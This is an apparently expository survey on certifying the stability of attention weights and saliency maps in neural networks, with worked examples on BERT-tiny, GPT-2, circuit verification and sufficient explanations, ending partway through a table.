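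The constraint that the weights sum to 1 is more useful for bounding the total weight on several tokens. Suppose there are three tokens, and the first two weights lie in $[0.2, 0.6]$ and the third in $[0.1, 0.3]$. Adding the lower limits guarantees only 0.4 for the first two together. But the third weight is at most 0.3, so the first two must total at least 0.7.

Requiring the attention weights to sum to 1 also tightens the bounds that a head passes to the next layer. If all three values are 10, the weighted average must be 10, but without the constraint, the same weight intervals allow anything from 5 to 15. In a test on a two-layer transformer with ε = 0.01, the constraint reduced the average width of the output bounds from 1.10 to 0.70.

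### Keeping track of the shared query

Zhang and colleagues use only the scores to check whether a token keeps the highest attention weight. They can do this because the token with the highest score always has the highest weight. They bound the difference between two scores directly, which works much better than bounding each score separately.

If the query in the small example can vary from 0.5 to 1.5, the first score lies between 1 and 3 and the second between 0.5 and 1.5. These intervals overlap, so a method that treats the scores separately can't rule out that the second token gets more weight than the first. It would allow weights of 0.33 for the first token, 0.55 for the second and 0.12 for the third. Requiring the weights to sum to one doesn't exclude this case, because they already do. But both scores use the same query, so their difference is $2q - q = q$. This is at least 0.5, so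 the first token always gets more weight than the second.

The method preserves such dependencies with *constrained polynomial zonotopes*. Each one describes a set of possible values using a polynomial in shared factors that range from −1 to 1, plus any equations the factors must satisfy. Here, with one shared factor $\alpha$, the query is $1 + 0.5\alpha$ and the two scores are $2 + \alpha$ and $1 + 0.5\alpha$. Adding or multiplying these polynomials is exact, whereas interval arithmetic loses the dependencies between the values.

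For full-length queries and keys, the score difference is a quadratic polynomial in the factors,

$$\Delta(\alpha) = c + \mathbf{a}^{\top}\alpha + \alpha^{\top}H\alpha,$$

with $H$ symmetric. Its largest value can't exceed

$$c + \sum_k |a_k| + \sum_k \max(0, H_{kk}) + 2\sum_{k<\ell} |H_{k\ell}|,$$

because this sum gives each term its largest possible value. If the bound is negative for every competitor of the top token, that token is certain to stay on top.

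The method gives a complete proof for the first layer of BERT-tiny, a language model with two layers and 4.4 million parameters. GPT-2 normalizes each token's vector before computing the scores, which isn't a polynomial operation, so the method adds an error term with its own formula. In parts of the appendix, Zhang and colleagues instead search for the largest value with a local optimizer, which can miss the maximum, so only the formula gives a proof.

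### Two GPT-2 heads with the same label

Zhang and colleagues studied two attention heads, 0.1 and 0.10, in the first layer of GPT-2 small, which has 124 million parameters. Kevin Wang and colleagues had earlier labeled them "duplicate-token heads". When a name occurs twice in a sentence, such a head attends from the second occurrence back to the first. Zhang and colleagues wrote 60 sentences with a repeated name and tested whether each head's top token at the second occurrence was certain to stay the same.

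| Head | Attends to the duplicate without any change | Certified, ε = 0.0005 | Certified, ε = 0.001 | Certified, ε = 0.002 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 60 of 60 | 100% | 95% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 36 of 60 | 1.7% | 0% | 0% |

At ε = 0.0005, head 0.10 therefore passed on every sentence and head 0.1 on only one. Zhang and colleagues describe this gap of 98 percentage points as invisible to anyone who inspects single inputs. But a difference is already visible in the unchanged sentences, since head 0.1 missed the duplicate in 24 of them. A head that often picks another token may be close to a tie even when it picks the right one, so a tiny change could switch its choice.

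A missing certificate could also mean that the bound is too loose, and the results for these sentences don't include attacks that would show whether it is. In a separate test on the same layer with ε = 0.001, the method certified 70.2 percent of cases, and attacks failed to change the top token in 72.7 percent. The bounds there are nearly as tight as possible, so head 0.1 is probably unstable.

Zhang and colleagues also certified groups of heads by requiring every head in the group to keep its top token. The two duplicate-token heads passed together on one of the 60 sentences at ε = 0.0005. Heads 0.3 and 0.4, which aren't labeled as duplicate-token heads, passed together on all 60, even at ε = 0.001. The certificate covers only the stability of a head's attention, which is separate from the role the head plays.

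In a small pruning experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained a transformer with 1,218 parameters and two heads to find a marked token. At ε = 0.02, they certified the top token in 97 percent of cases for one head and 72 percent for the other. The less stable head was more useful because its attention followed the marked token as the input changed. With only that head, the network remained 100 percent accurate under attack, compared with 90 percent with only the more stable head.

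They repeated this with 20 random seeds. Average accuracy under attack was 84.5 percent after removing the more stable head and 78.5 percent after removing the head with the smaller gradient. The two rules chose different heads in eight of the 20 runs. The accuracy in every run is a multiple of ten percent, so each was presumably measured on about ten inputs. This is a toy result, but a useful warning against treating a head's stability as a sign of quality.

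### From tiny changes to paraphrases

The values of ε in these tests are too small to cover even a one-word change. In BERT-tiny's vocabulary, the closest pair of tokens differs by 0.030 in at least one coordinate, and the median distance from a token to its nearest neighbor is 0.106. An ε of 0.002 covers only 7 percent of the smallest gap.

A test with paraphrases comes closer to a semantic perturbation. Zhang and colleagues took five versions of a sentence with the same number of tokens, averaged their vectors at each position, and built a set around the average:

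$$Z_t = \bar x_t + \sum_{i=1}^{5} \alpha_i\,(x_t^{(i)} - \bar x_t), \qquad \alpha_i \in [-1, 1].$$

The set contains all five sentences, every mixture of them, and many other points that don't correspond to any sentence. It can be up to 3,500 times as wide as the small-noise set. Requiring equal lengths avoids having to transfer a score from one word to a four-word phrase, but it excludes most paraphrases.

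With ε = 0.002, both heads in BERT-tiny's first layer passed every check. On three sets of paraphrases, they differed:

| Property | Head 0 | Head 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Top token certified | 43–57% | 0–57% |
| Weight of at least 0.2 on the chosen token certified | 71% | 14–71% |
| Width of the entropy range | about 0.68 | 0.88–1.41 |

Head 0 has better results overall, though the two heads' ranges overlap on the first two properties. The percentages are all multiples of one-seventh, so each was probably calculated over seven token positions. Seven positions are enough to show that the method can handle meaningful sets of changes, but too few to conclude much about the two heads.

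### Deeper layers depend on sampling

Passing a zonotope through the network layer by layer makes it grow so much that the bounds become useless. On a four-layer test network with ε = 0.01, this approach certified nothing in the third and fourth layers. Zhang and colleagues therefore replace all the layers below the target with a single linear approximation at the original input. They keep the directions in which the approximation changes most, and add an error margin that covers the other directions and an estimate of how far the true network differs from the approximation.

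This recovers many certificates. The table gives the share of cases in which the top token stays the same:

| Model and layer | ε | Certified | Attacks failed | Plain intervals | Seconds per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-tiny, second | 0.002 | 92.5% | 95.0% | 3.8% | 0.7 |
| GPT-2 small, first | 0.001 | 70.2% | 72.7% | 52.3% | about 5 |
| GPT-2 small, second | 0.001 | 47.9% | 78.1% | 26.9% | about 22 |
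| GPT-2 small, third | 0.001 | 27.1% | 62.5% | 21.9% | not given |
| GPT-2 medium, second | 0.0005 | 41.1% | 90.9% | 10.7% | about 2,700 |

GPT-2 medium has 355 million parameters and 24 layers, so a 45-minute run on one short text reaches only the second layer. When ε doubles to 0.001, the certified share falls from 41.1 to 13.5 percent. Zhang and colleagues mainly attribute the gap between certificates and attacks to the method keeping only 128 of 8,192 directions for this model. The run times are uncertain. For the second layer of GPT-2 small, the appendix gives about 130 seconds for the linear approximation and 90 for the rest, ten times the figure in the table.

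The larger problem is the error estimate. Zhang and colleagues sample 30 points near the original input, record the largest change in the gradient, and multiply it by a safety factor. The largest sampled change may be smaller than the true maximum, and a factor of 1.5 or 2 isn't guaranteed to make up the difference. The estimate isn't a certificate by the usual standard, because it is neither a proof nor a statistical guarantee with a known error probability.

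In a related test of GPT-2's next-token predictions, targeted attacks exposed two false certificates produced with a factor of 1.5. Zhang and colleagues raised the factor to 2 and then found no contradictions in 450 tests of outputs on BERT-tiny and GPT-2. At ε = 0.002, the larger factor lowered the certified share for GPT-2 from 54 to 40 percent. However, they chose it because it removed the known failures, so success on the same cases is weak evidence that it will hold elsewhere.

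Zhang and colleagues also have a proven bound on the error, but it is very loose. For the fourth layer of the small test network at ε = 0.005, the bound is about 125, while the sampled estimate is 0.06. They cite the size of this gap as evidence that sampling is safe, but the gap is equally consistent with an estimate that is too low.

Some of the published figures contradict the claim that all the results are sound. A sound method can't certify a property that an attack breaks, so the certified share can't exceed the share that survives attack. For the total-weight property in GPT-2's first layer at ε = 0.005, the method certified 85.4 percent of 480 cases, but only 44.8 percent survived attack. At least 194 cases must have been both certified and broken, unless the two figures measure different things. The certified entropy ranges in that layer are also narrower than the ranges the attacks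 found.

The top-token results for the same layer show no such conflict. A check on a tiny model also found none, with the certificates agreeing with all 256 corners of the allowed range in each of 24 cases. The comparison of heads 0.1 and 0.10 uses the top-token property, so it is among the better-supported findings. However, the property failed the consistency check in the fourth layer of the small test network, where 85 percent of 40 cases were certified but only 80 percent survived attack.

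### Do the weights explain the prediction?

Even a flawless certificate would show only that a head's attention stays the same. Whether this helps explain the prediction has been disputed since *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) tested two properties one would expect of an explanation: that attention weights agree with other measures of a word's importance, and that different weights lead to a different prediction.

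Jain and Wallace found that neither held consistently. Most of their networks were BiLSTMs, which read a text in both directions and then use one attention layer to combine the results. The average rank correlation between attention weights and gradients ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 across their datasets and classes. In one negative film review, the original weights highlighted the word "waste". They found other weights that highlighted "was" and gave practically the same prediction.

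The correlations were higher, from 0.48 to 0.84, in simpler networks that process each word separately before the attention layer. This is probably because a BiLSTM has already mixed information from neighboring words, so the weight at one position no longer corresponds to one word. The same is true of a transformer after its first layer. A certificate for a deeper layer therefore applies to positions in the text, each of which may carry information from many words.

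Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but objected to the second test. Jain and Wallace had replaced the weights separately for each text, although the network computes them with components trained together with the rest of it. Nobody had shown that a trained network could produce the alternative weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention can provide *an* explanation without being the only possible one. Unsurprisingly, many sets of weights give the same result, since an average film review has 179 words and the output is a single number.

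They first checked whether the networks needed attention by training versions with equal attention weights for every position. On a task of sorting news articles, the F1 score (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) fell only from 0.964 to 0.960. On a task of identifying diabetes from hospital records, it fell from 0.775 to 0.706. They concluded that a task where attention makes so little difference can't be used to test whether attention explains anything.

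In another test, Wiegreffe and Pinter gave the BiLSTM's attention weights to a simpler network that processes each word separately. On the diabetes task, this network scored 0.404 with equal weights, 0.699 with weights it learned itself, and 0.753 with the BiLSTM's. They then trained networks to make similar predictions with different attention weights. These weights were much less useful to the simpler network on three of four tasks, but just as useful on the fourth, anemia.

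This is good evidence that the weights aren't arbitrary, but weaker evidence that they explain the original prediction, because the BiLSTM had processed the whole text and its attention weights could carry some of the information it had computed. In the AIhub summary *explaining machine learning models for natural language* (2020), Wiegreffe and Pinter warn against drawing one conclusion for all models and recommend testing each task separately.

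Later work has mostly narrowed the question. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) asked why anyone would use attention weights to measure how much each input word matters, when saliency methods already aim to do that. In *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, Akula and Zhu (2022) studied whether attention helped people to trust and rely on a model appropriately in tasks where it does agree with measures of importance. They concluded that it could not serve as an explanation even in those tasks. *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023) did not expect the debate to end soon.

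Attention weights are better suited to describing what a head does. *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025) reviews studies in which heads consistently attend to a fixed position or to a grammatical relation. The duplicate-token label is one such description, and a certificate can show whether it holds beyond the sentences already checked. Explaining an output also requires showing that attention affects the model's behavior. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) tests this more directly in GPT-2, LLaMA and OPT models by redistributing 16 to 24 percent of the attention and checking whether the model's behavior changes as predicted.

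### Circuits that provably match the network

A guarantee can include the output if it covers a whole circuit instead of a single set of weights. To test whether a circuit really performs its task, researchers fix the rest of the network's components at constant values, often zero, and see whether the output stays nearly the same. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, require this for a continuous range of inputs $\mathcal{Z}$:

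$$\forall z \in \mathcal{Z}:\quad \lVert f_C(z) - f_G(z)\rVert \le \delta,$$

where $f_G$ is the full network and $f_C$ is the circuit with everything else held constant. They combine the two into one larger network with a shared input, so an ordinary verifier can bound the difference between their outputs. As with saliency maps, the meaning of δ depends on the scale of the scores.

Their algorithm starts with the full network and removes one component at a time, as long as the verifier can still prove the condition. They compared it with the same procedure using sampled inputs:

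| Dataset | Sampled circuits that hold over the range | Average size, sampled | Average size, proven | Time, proven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 46.5% | 16.5 | 19.2 | 2,971 s |
| MNIST | 19.2% | 12.6 | 15.8 | 612 s |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 27.6% | 28.9 | 29.6 | 991 s |
| TaxiNet (aircraft taxiing) | 9.5% | 5.8 | 6.8 | 180 s |

All the proven circuits hold over the whole range by construction, while most of the sampled circuits fail on some input close to the ones they worked on. The proven circuits need only one to three more components on average, but finding them takes minutes instead of a fraction of a second.

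Fixing the other components at zero is somewhat arbitrary, since they may never all be zero in normal use. Hadad and colleagues therefore define a second guarantee, in which those components may take any values they reach for inputs in the range. Between 38 and 58 percent of the circuits found by fixing the rest at zero met this condition.

A proven circuit can still contain unnecessary parts. Suppose one component computes the right answer and two others cancel each other out. Removing either of the two breaks the circuit, but removing both leaves it working. A search that removes one component at a time would therefore keep all three. Hadad and colleagues prove that this can't happen if adding components never breaks a valid circuit. They also prove that their two guarantees together ensure this property under certain conditions.

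The smoothing method in *Certified Circuits* doesn't prove that a circuit matches the network over a continuous range of inputs, although the paper reports that its circuits work better on unfamiliar data.

The components that Hadad and colleagues study could in principle be attention heads. This would connect a head's role to the output, which certified attention weights can't do. Their experiments use only neurons and convolutional filters in image networks. The small vision transformers that current verifiers can handle would be a good place to try attention heads.

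## Does a stable map show that the decision has a valid basis?

A stable map doesn't show this by itself. Attention robustness supports a claim about the basis of a decision only as part of a longer argument:

1. The map of the original image highlights proper evidence, such as the animal.
2. The map is faithful, meaning that it reflects what the network's output in fact depends on.
3. For every perturbation in the range, the map stays within δ of the expected map.

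Therefore, the network decides on a valid basis throughout the range.

Verification establishes only the third premise. An engineer usually judges the original map by eye and assumes that the attribution method makes it faithful. Faithfulness also has to hold for every image in the range, because a map that describes the network well on the original image may describe it badly on a darkened one.

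Munakata and colleagues say that a network is still "paying proper attention" within a robust range, but elsewhere they say that the method shows how far a network classifies "with the same basis" under perturbation. The second claim is weaker because it doesn't require the original map to be right. If a network relied on snow before the perturbation, a stable and faithful map shows that it still does.

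### The case for the test

The case for checking maps is strongest when the image no longer contains any evidence. A classifier must label even an all-black picture. If that label is "8", a handwritten "8" can fade to black and still be classified as "8". The darkened "8" described earlier is a milder case. An attention robustness check can reject such ranges of brightness without anyone having to decide when the digit becomes unreadable.

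Munakata and colleagues explain that a second perturbation, such as a patch, can alter pixels that the network should be ignoring, so a collapsed map also indicates a risk from combined changes. The test is therefore a useful filter for label certificates that cover too much. It is much less clear what an engineer learns when a map passes the test.

### A stable map of snow

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin deliberately trained the husky and wolf classifier to be bad for their paper *"Why Should I Trust You?"* (2016). They chose 20 training photographs so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. The trained classifier predicted "wolf" when there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture.

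They then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Two predictions were wrong, one for a wolf without snow and one for a husky in snow. At first, 10 of the 27 trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a feature it might be using. After the students saw LIME's explanations, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

The explanations worked here because people looked at them and knew that snow is not part of a wolf. A stability test would not have helped. Consider a classifier that counts bright pixels,

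$$f(x) = \sum_i \max(0,\, x_i - 0.8),$$

and answers "wolf" if the result is above zero. Take a picture with two animal pixels of 0.5 and 0.4 and two snow pixels of 1. Its gradient is $(0, 0, 1, 1)$. If the picture moves by whole pixels and the snow stays in the frame, the map moves with it exactly. If the picture darkens by less than 0.2, the map doesn't change. The attention inconsistency is zero in both cases, so the classifier passes at any tolerance, and the label is stable too. Yet the animal never affects the score.

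A network that identifies wolves by the snow around them may even have steadier saliency maps than one that relies on the animal's face. Snow covers a large area and looks much the same throughout, whereas telling a husky from a wolf by its face depends on fine detail. If real networks behave this way, choosing the network with the steadiest maps could favor the one that relies on snow.

### Does the map depend on the network at all?

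A faithful map must at least change when the network changes. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* tests this in two ways. One test replaces a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output to the input, and compares the maps before and after. The other trains a second network on the same images with shuffled labels until its training accuracy exceeds 95 percent. This network can only have memorized the labels, and it does no better than guessing on new images.

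| Method | After randomizing the weights | After training on shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | map changes | map changes |
| Grad-CAM | map changes | map changes and breaks up |
| Integrated gradients, gradient × input | signs change, outline of the object remains | signs change, outline remains |
| Guided backpropagation | no change | still covers most of the digit |

Guided backpropagation computes the gradient but sets negative values to zero during the backward pass through each ReLU. The paper compares the resulting maps with the output of an edge detector, which produces strikingly similar pictures without a network or training data.

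An edge detector would also do very well on attention robustness. Its output moves with the image and stays the same under a uniform change in brightness, as long as no pixel values are cut off. The output satisfies both rules that Munakata and colleagues state for expected maps, although it has no connection to any decision.

The plain gradient, which their algorithm verifies, passes both randomization tests. Researchers dispute how much this proves. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) also found that methods that leave the backward pass unmodified respond to randomization, but that the outcome depends on how the random weights are drawn. It suggests that random weights may make a network's function less smooth and its gradients noisier. A map could then change because the randomized network is less smooth, whether or not the original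 map showed what the trained network had learned.

*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, the 2022 paper that showed that noise can score well on such comparisons, also objects that randomizing the upper layers leaves the lower ones intact, so channels with large activations will probably still contribute strongly to the output. Even a perfectly faithful map should therefore somewhat resemble the original, and the method whose maps change most isn't necessarily the best.

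Researchers can also design a saliency method to pass a randomization test. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) modifies gradient × input by making the classes compete for each pixel. For a network fitted to randomized data, the ordinary method's map still shows the outline of a handwritten "3", but the modified method's map doesn't. Removing this misleading outline doesn't show that the network uses the remaining pixels. Passing a randomization test is only weak evidence for a method, although failing one is good evidence against it.

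### Faithful to which change?

The most stable map possible is a constant one. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, therefore pair their measure of sensitivity, the largest change in the map within a given distance of the input, with a measure of faithfulness. For a map $\Phi$ and a random change $I$ to the input, the *infidelity* is

$$\mathbb{E}_I\Big[\big(I^{\top}\Phi - (f(x) - f(x - I))\big)^2\Big].$$

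The first term is the map's predicted change in the score, and the second is the actual change. A low value means the map predicts well.

The map with the lowest infidelity depends on how one changes the input. For tiny changes to single features, it is the gradient. For setting one feature at a time to zero, it is the occlusion map divided by the feature values. For replacing the whole input with a baseline, it is any map whose entries, each multiplied by the change in its feature, add up to the difference in score, as they do for integrated gradients.

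In the two-pixel network from the exact search, the gradient is perfectly faithful under one of these choices of changes and worse than a blank map under another. At the image $(0.9, 0.5)$, the score is 0.8 and the gradient is $(2, 0)$, which predicts the effect of tiny changes perfectly. Setting the first pixel to zero lowers the score by 0.8, but the gradient predicts a drop of 1.8. Setting the second to zero raises the score by 0.1, but the gradient predicts no change. Averaged over the two deletions, the gradient's infidelity is 0.505. A blank map, which is perfectly stable but contains no information about the decision, has a lower infidelity of 0.325. Most of the gradient's error is one of scale, since multiplying it by 0.44 would reduce its infidelity to about 0.005.

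Nearly constant maps also occur in practice, as with the final-layer gradients that Anani and colleagues certified.

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) treats the choice of comparison as something to justify openly. It argues that the justification can come from what the explanation is meant to explain, from rules on what it must disclose, or from the purpose of the disclosure. Its case study is a procedure from researchers at the bank Wells Fargo for choosing the reasons in adverse action notices, which tell applicants why a lender turned them down. The paper reconstructs the evaluation under which the procedure's chosen reasons rank highest, then examines whether the setting justifies that evaluation. For the wolf classifier, the relevant comparison is presumably between the scores with and without the snow, whereas a gradient measures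 the effect of making the snow very slightly darker.

### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that some widely used methods can't be relied on for such questions. Their main theorem concerns methods that are both complete and linear. A method is *complete* if its attributions add up to the difference between the score and a baseline score. It is *linear* if its attributions for the sum of two functions equal the sum of its attributions for each function. Integrated gradients has both properties, and so does SHAP, which averages a feature's contribution over many combinations of the other features.

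The theorem treats the user's question as a hypothesis test. The user might ask, for example, whether the score rises or falls when a feature of the input changes slightly. If the class of possible models is moderately rich, as it is for neural networks, a conclusion drawn from the attribution can be no better than a random guess.

Two functions of one feature show why:

$$f(x) = x, \qquad h(x) = \min(3x,\; 2 - x).$$

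Both $f$ and $h$ are 0 at $x = 0$ and 1 at $x = 1$, so integrated gradients with a baseline of zero gives the feature an attribution of 1 in both cases. But a slight increase from $x = 1$ raises $f$ and lowers $h$. The attribution doesn't reflect this difference because it depends on the whole path from the baseline, not just on how the function behaves near $x = 1$.

The plain gradient isn't complete, so this theorem doesn't cover it. Its values of 1 and −1 immediately distinguish the two functions, but they give no information about behavior farther away. The theorem describes what can go wrong across a class of functions, and a particular trained network may be better behaved. Without evidence that it is, even a stable integrated-gradients map has values compatible with opposite behavior near the image. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then running the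 model repeatedly on inputs chosen to answer it.

### Cues that nobody suspects

Snow is visible, and most people know that it shouldn't matter. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied harder cases in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They added a tag, a stripe or a background blur to X-rays of hands and knees and to photographs of dogs, so that the artifact predicted the label. They compared networks trained on these images, which verifiably relied on the artifact, with networks trained normally.

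They asked whether a map reveals the artifact to someone who already knows what to look for, and whether maps of images without the artifact give a user any reason to suspect the network. They also checked for false alarms, in which a normal network's map seems to show reliance on an artifact that the network doesn't use.

The explanations were ineffective when the user didn't know the artifact in advance, especially for blur. A heatmap can highlight a tag in a corner, but there is no obvious way for it to show that the decision depends on how sharp the background is. The explanations also produced false alarms. An engineer can therefore accept a map that misses a spurious cue, or reject a network that ignores the cue its map highlights. A proof that the map is stable extends either mistake to the whole range the proof covers.

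### Does smoothing a map make it less faithful?

Maps could also become more stable by becoming less faithful, in which case a certificate of stability would be a bad sign. In *Robust Explanation for Free or At the Cost of Faithfulness*, Tan and Tian (2023) prove that the robustness of an explanation depends on the robustness of the model, so a robust model's maps are already robust. For other models, averaging over nearby inputs, weighted by a kernel, produces strictly more robust maps. But they argue that a method may become less faithful as it becomes more robust, and prove this trade-off for SmoothGrad. Their experiments on six explanation methods and four network architectures agree with the theory.

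*Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps* puts a formula to the loss. If an image has $m$ input values and the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, the expected distance between the smoothed and the original gradient map is at most

$$\Lambda\,\sigma\sqrt{m},$$

where $\Lambda$ depends on the sizes of the network's weight matrices. An upper limit that rises with $\sigma$ doesn't prove that the distance itself rises, but the paper's experiments show the same pattern. The stability it gains in return is stability under retraining, not under changes to the image.

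The factor $\sigma\sqrt m$ is also roughly the distance between a noisy copy and the original image. For the pixel certificates by Anani and colleagues, with $\sigma = 0.15$ and 150,528 input values, this distance is about 58, while the certificates cover changes of length at most 0.10. The certified map therefore summarizes the network's behavior on images hundreds of times farther from the original than those the certificate covers.

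This paper defines fidelity as closeness to the unsmoothed map, so any smoothing that changes the map counts as a loss of fidelity, even where the raw gradient explains the model poorly. Yeh and colleagues instead measure infidelity by changes in the model's output, and find that moderate smoothing lowers both sensitivity and infidelity in most of their experiments.

Both can be right, as a single ReLU shows. At $x = 0.01$, the gradient of $\max(0, x)$ is 1. Averaging the gradient over noise with a standard deviation of 0.25 gives about 0.52. If the input goes up or down by 0.5 with equal probability, the plain gradient has an infidelity of 0.12 and the smoothed one 0.06. For changes of 0.001, the plain gradient is exact and the smoothed one is too small by almost half. Removing snow from a photograph is a large change, so the plain gradient is not necessarily the more faithful map of its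 effect.

*Is your explanation stable?* (2022) stabilizes maps by sampling and statistical testing, and the effect on faithfulness also depends on the choice of measure. Some methods became slightly less faithful on standard measures, but faithfulness rose significantly on the paper's own "robust" versions of those measures. Part of that rise is expected because the robust versions have robustness built in.

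### Do smoother networks have better maps?

Training a smoother network removes the need to smooth its maps afterward. Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) compare the two approaches in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*. They measure how grainy a map is by its average spatial frequency, and estimate a method's "explanation gap" by how far its maps differ from the plain gradient on this measure. The averages below, in units of $10^{-4}$, come from 1,000 Imagenette images and two convolutional networks, one with ReLUs and one with softplus (κ = 0.9).

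| Method | Graininess, ReLU | Gap, ReLU | Graininess, softplus | Gap, softplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.390 | 0 | 0.202 | 0 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.286 | 0.104 | 0.196 | 0.005 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.396 | 0.007 | 0.205 | 0.003 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.293 | 0.097 | 0.177 | 0.025 |

The softplus network's raw gradient is less grainy than SmoothGrad's average on the ReLU network, and it is the gradient of the model itself, not of a smoothed version. To keep the comparison fair, the researchers stopped training at a set validation accuracy for each dataset.

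This shows that maps can be stable without smoothing after training, but not that they highlight the right evidence. The plain gradient has a gap of zero by definition. For the other methods, the gap measures only differences in graininess. Shifting a map doesn't change the value, which Mehrpanah and colleagues consider an advantage. Moving the bright area from the wolf to the snow could therefore leave the gap at zero.

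*Towards Faithful Explanations for Text Classification with Robustness Improvement* (2023) offers more direct support. Making text classifiers more robust improved their explanations on measures of faithfulness, though the paper warns that these measures aren't comprehensive and that no theory yet explains the link. The financial networks that Wicker and colleagues deliberately biased are also supporting evidence, because the true basis for their decisions was known and certified training made it easier to see.

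*Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) reports that adversarial training, which trains a network on inputs altered to fool it, makes gradient maps sparser and more stable when the input changes. But the maps become less stable relative to changes in the network's output, and they sometimes lose relevant parts of the object. Smoothing the feature maps inside the network during adversarial training reduced the problem, and people rated the resulting maps as more sufficient and trustworthy. These ratings measure how convincing a map is, but they can't confirm that it is faithful, because people can't see what the network uses.

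*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) is the most optimistic, arguing that robust interpretations should help uncover causally faithful ones and that some insights should hold across different methods. This argument assumes that robust interpretations are generally faithful, but constant maps and edge detectors can be robust without being faithful. Agreement between methods adds evidence when they work differently, but adds little when they share a flaw. For example, gradient × input and integrated gradients both multiply by the input, so both keep its outline.

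### A failed test with the same evidence

Failing the test doesn't prove that the basis is invalid, either. Suppose a network scores a dog by the brighter of two neighboring pixels on its ear, $f(x) = \max(x_1, x_2)$, and their values are 0.80 and 0.79. A faint patch that adds 0.02 to the second pixel raises the score from 0.80 to 0.81. The gradient changes from $(1, 0)$ to $(0, 1)$, a distance of 1.41, and the pixels' ranking in the map reverses. The map fails the test if the tolerance is 1, although the network still uses the brightness of the same ear.

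A coarser map that adds up the scores for the whole ear would not change. *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (2025) also suggests that meaningful directions may be clearer in local averages than in the gradient at a single point. Its method gets a similar effect by softening the on-off switching of neurons instead of averaging over noise. But Mehrpanah and colleagues note that ReLU networks sometimes rely on individual pixels, and averaging would hide that.

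A map can therefore fail the stability check merely because the gradient jumped between equivalent pixels. An engineer would learn more by also checking whether the score and the share of the map that falls on the animal changed at the same point.

### Where the missing premises could come from

Annotated object masks, which mark the pixels that belong to the animal, would let an engineer apply the earlier rule that at least 60 percent of the map must lie on the animal, instead of judging by eye. The threshold should account for the mask's area, because if the animal fills 40 percent of the picture, a uniform map already puts 40 percent there.

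A verifier could also directly prove that at least 60 percent of the saliency stays on the animal. For a brightness change, the mask stays in place, so exact search needs only one calculation per activation region. This would cover the first and third premises without an expected map or a tolerance δ. But a mask can't show whether the network uses the dog's face or its collar, and it excludes context that may be legitimate, such as the water around a boat.

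One can test the decision itself by changing a suspected cue and checking whether the label changes. In the bright-pixel classifier, replacing the two snow pixels with grass of value 0.4 lowers the score from 0.4 to 0, which changes the label even though the animal stays the same. For a real network, one would combine each animal with each background and check whether the label changes with the animal or with the background. The students in the husky study saw two such combinations, the wolf without snow and the husky in snow.

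A gradual replacement is a semantic perturbation with one parameter,

$$x(t) = x_{\text{animal}} + (1-t)\,x_{\text{snow}} + t\,x_{\text{grass}}, \qquad 0 \le t \le 1,$$

where each term is zero outside its part of the picture. It is linear in $t$, so the exact methods for labels could prove that the label survives every stage. This requires someone to suspect the snow first. It also requires a realistic replacement, because a crude one can change the score through its own artifacts. Kwiatkowska and Zhang describe explanations that avoid choosing a suspect by requiring the highlighted features to be logically sufficient for the prediction.

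Researchers could test whether stability is any evidence of validity by planting a spurious cue in the training data of one group of networks but not another. The two groups should be equally accurate on ordinary test images, and the same verifier should be run on both. Suppose half of all networks have a valid basis for their decisions. If 80 percent of those networks pass and 40 percent of the rest pass, a pass raises the probability of a valid basis from 50 to 67 percent. If both groups pass equally often, the probability stays at 50 percent.

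Munakata and colleagues tested no networks with planted cues, so their experiments can't provide these rates. The shuffled-label networks from the randomization tests would be an easy place to start, because whatever they rely on is unrelated to the true class of a new image.

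## Which guarantees tie the highlighted features to the decision?

A verifier can prove that the prediction can't change as long as the highlighted features keep their values, rather than proving that the map keeps its appearance. A set of features with this property is called a *sufficient explanation*, or an abductive explanation. The property doesn't depend on an expected map, a tolerance δ, or the scale of the scores.

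Let $A$ be the highlighted set, and let every other feature vary by up to $\varepsilon$. The set is sufficient for the input $x$ if every $x'$ with

$$x'_i = x_i \ \text{ for } i \in A \qquad\text{and}\qquad |x'_i - x_i| \le \varepsilon \ \text{ for } i \notin A$$

has the same label as $x$. The set of all features always qualifies, so only smaller sets are informative. A sufficient set is *minimal* if removing any one feature breaks the guarantee, and *minimum* if no sufficient set has fewer features. The empty set is sufficient if the label survives every change of up to ε, which is classification robustness. In that case, the explanation highlights nothing, and an engineer has to choose a wider range to learn which features matter.

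### Three features, two minimal sets

Suppose a classifier answers "yes" if $2x_1 + x_2 + x_3 > 1.5$. The input is $(1, 1, 1)$, and free features can take any value from 0 to 1.

| Features held fixed | Lowest possible total | Sufficient? |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | no |
| only 2, or only 3 | 1 | no |
| only 1 | 2 | yes |
| 2 and 3 | 2 | yes |

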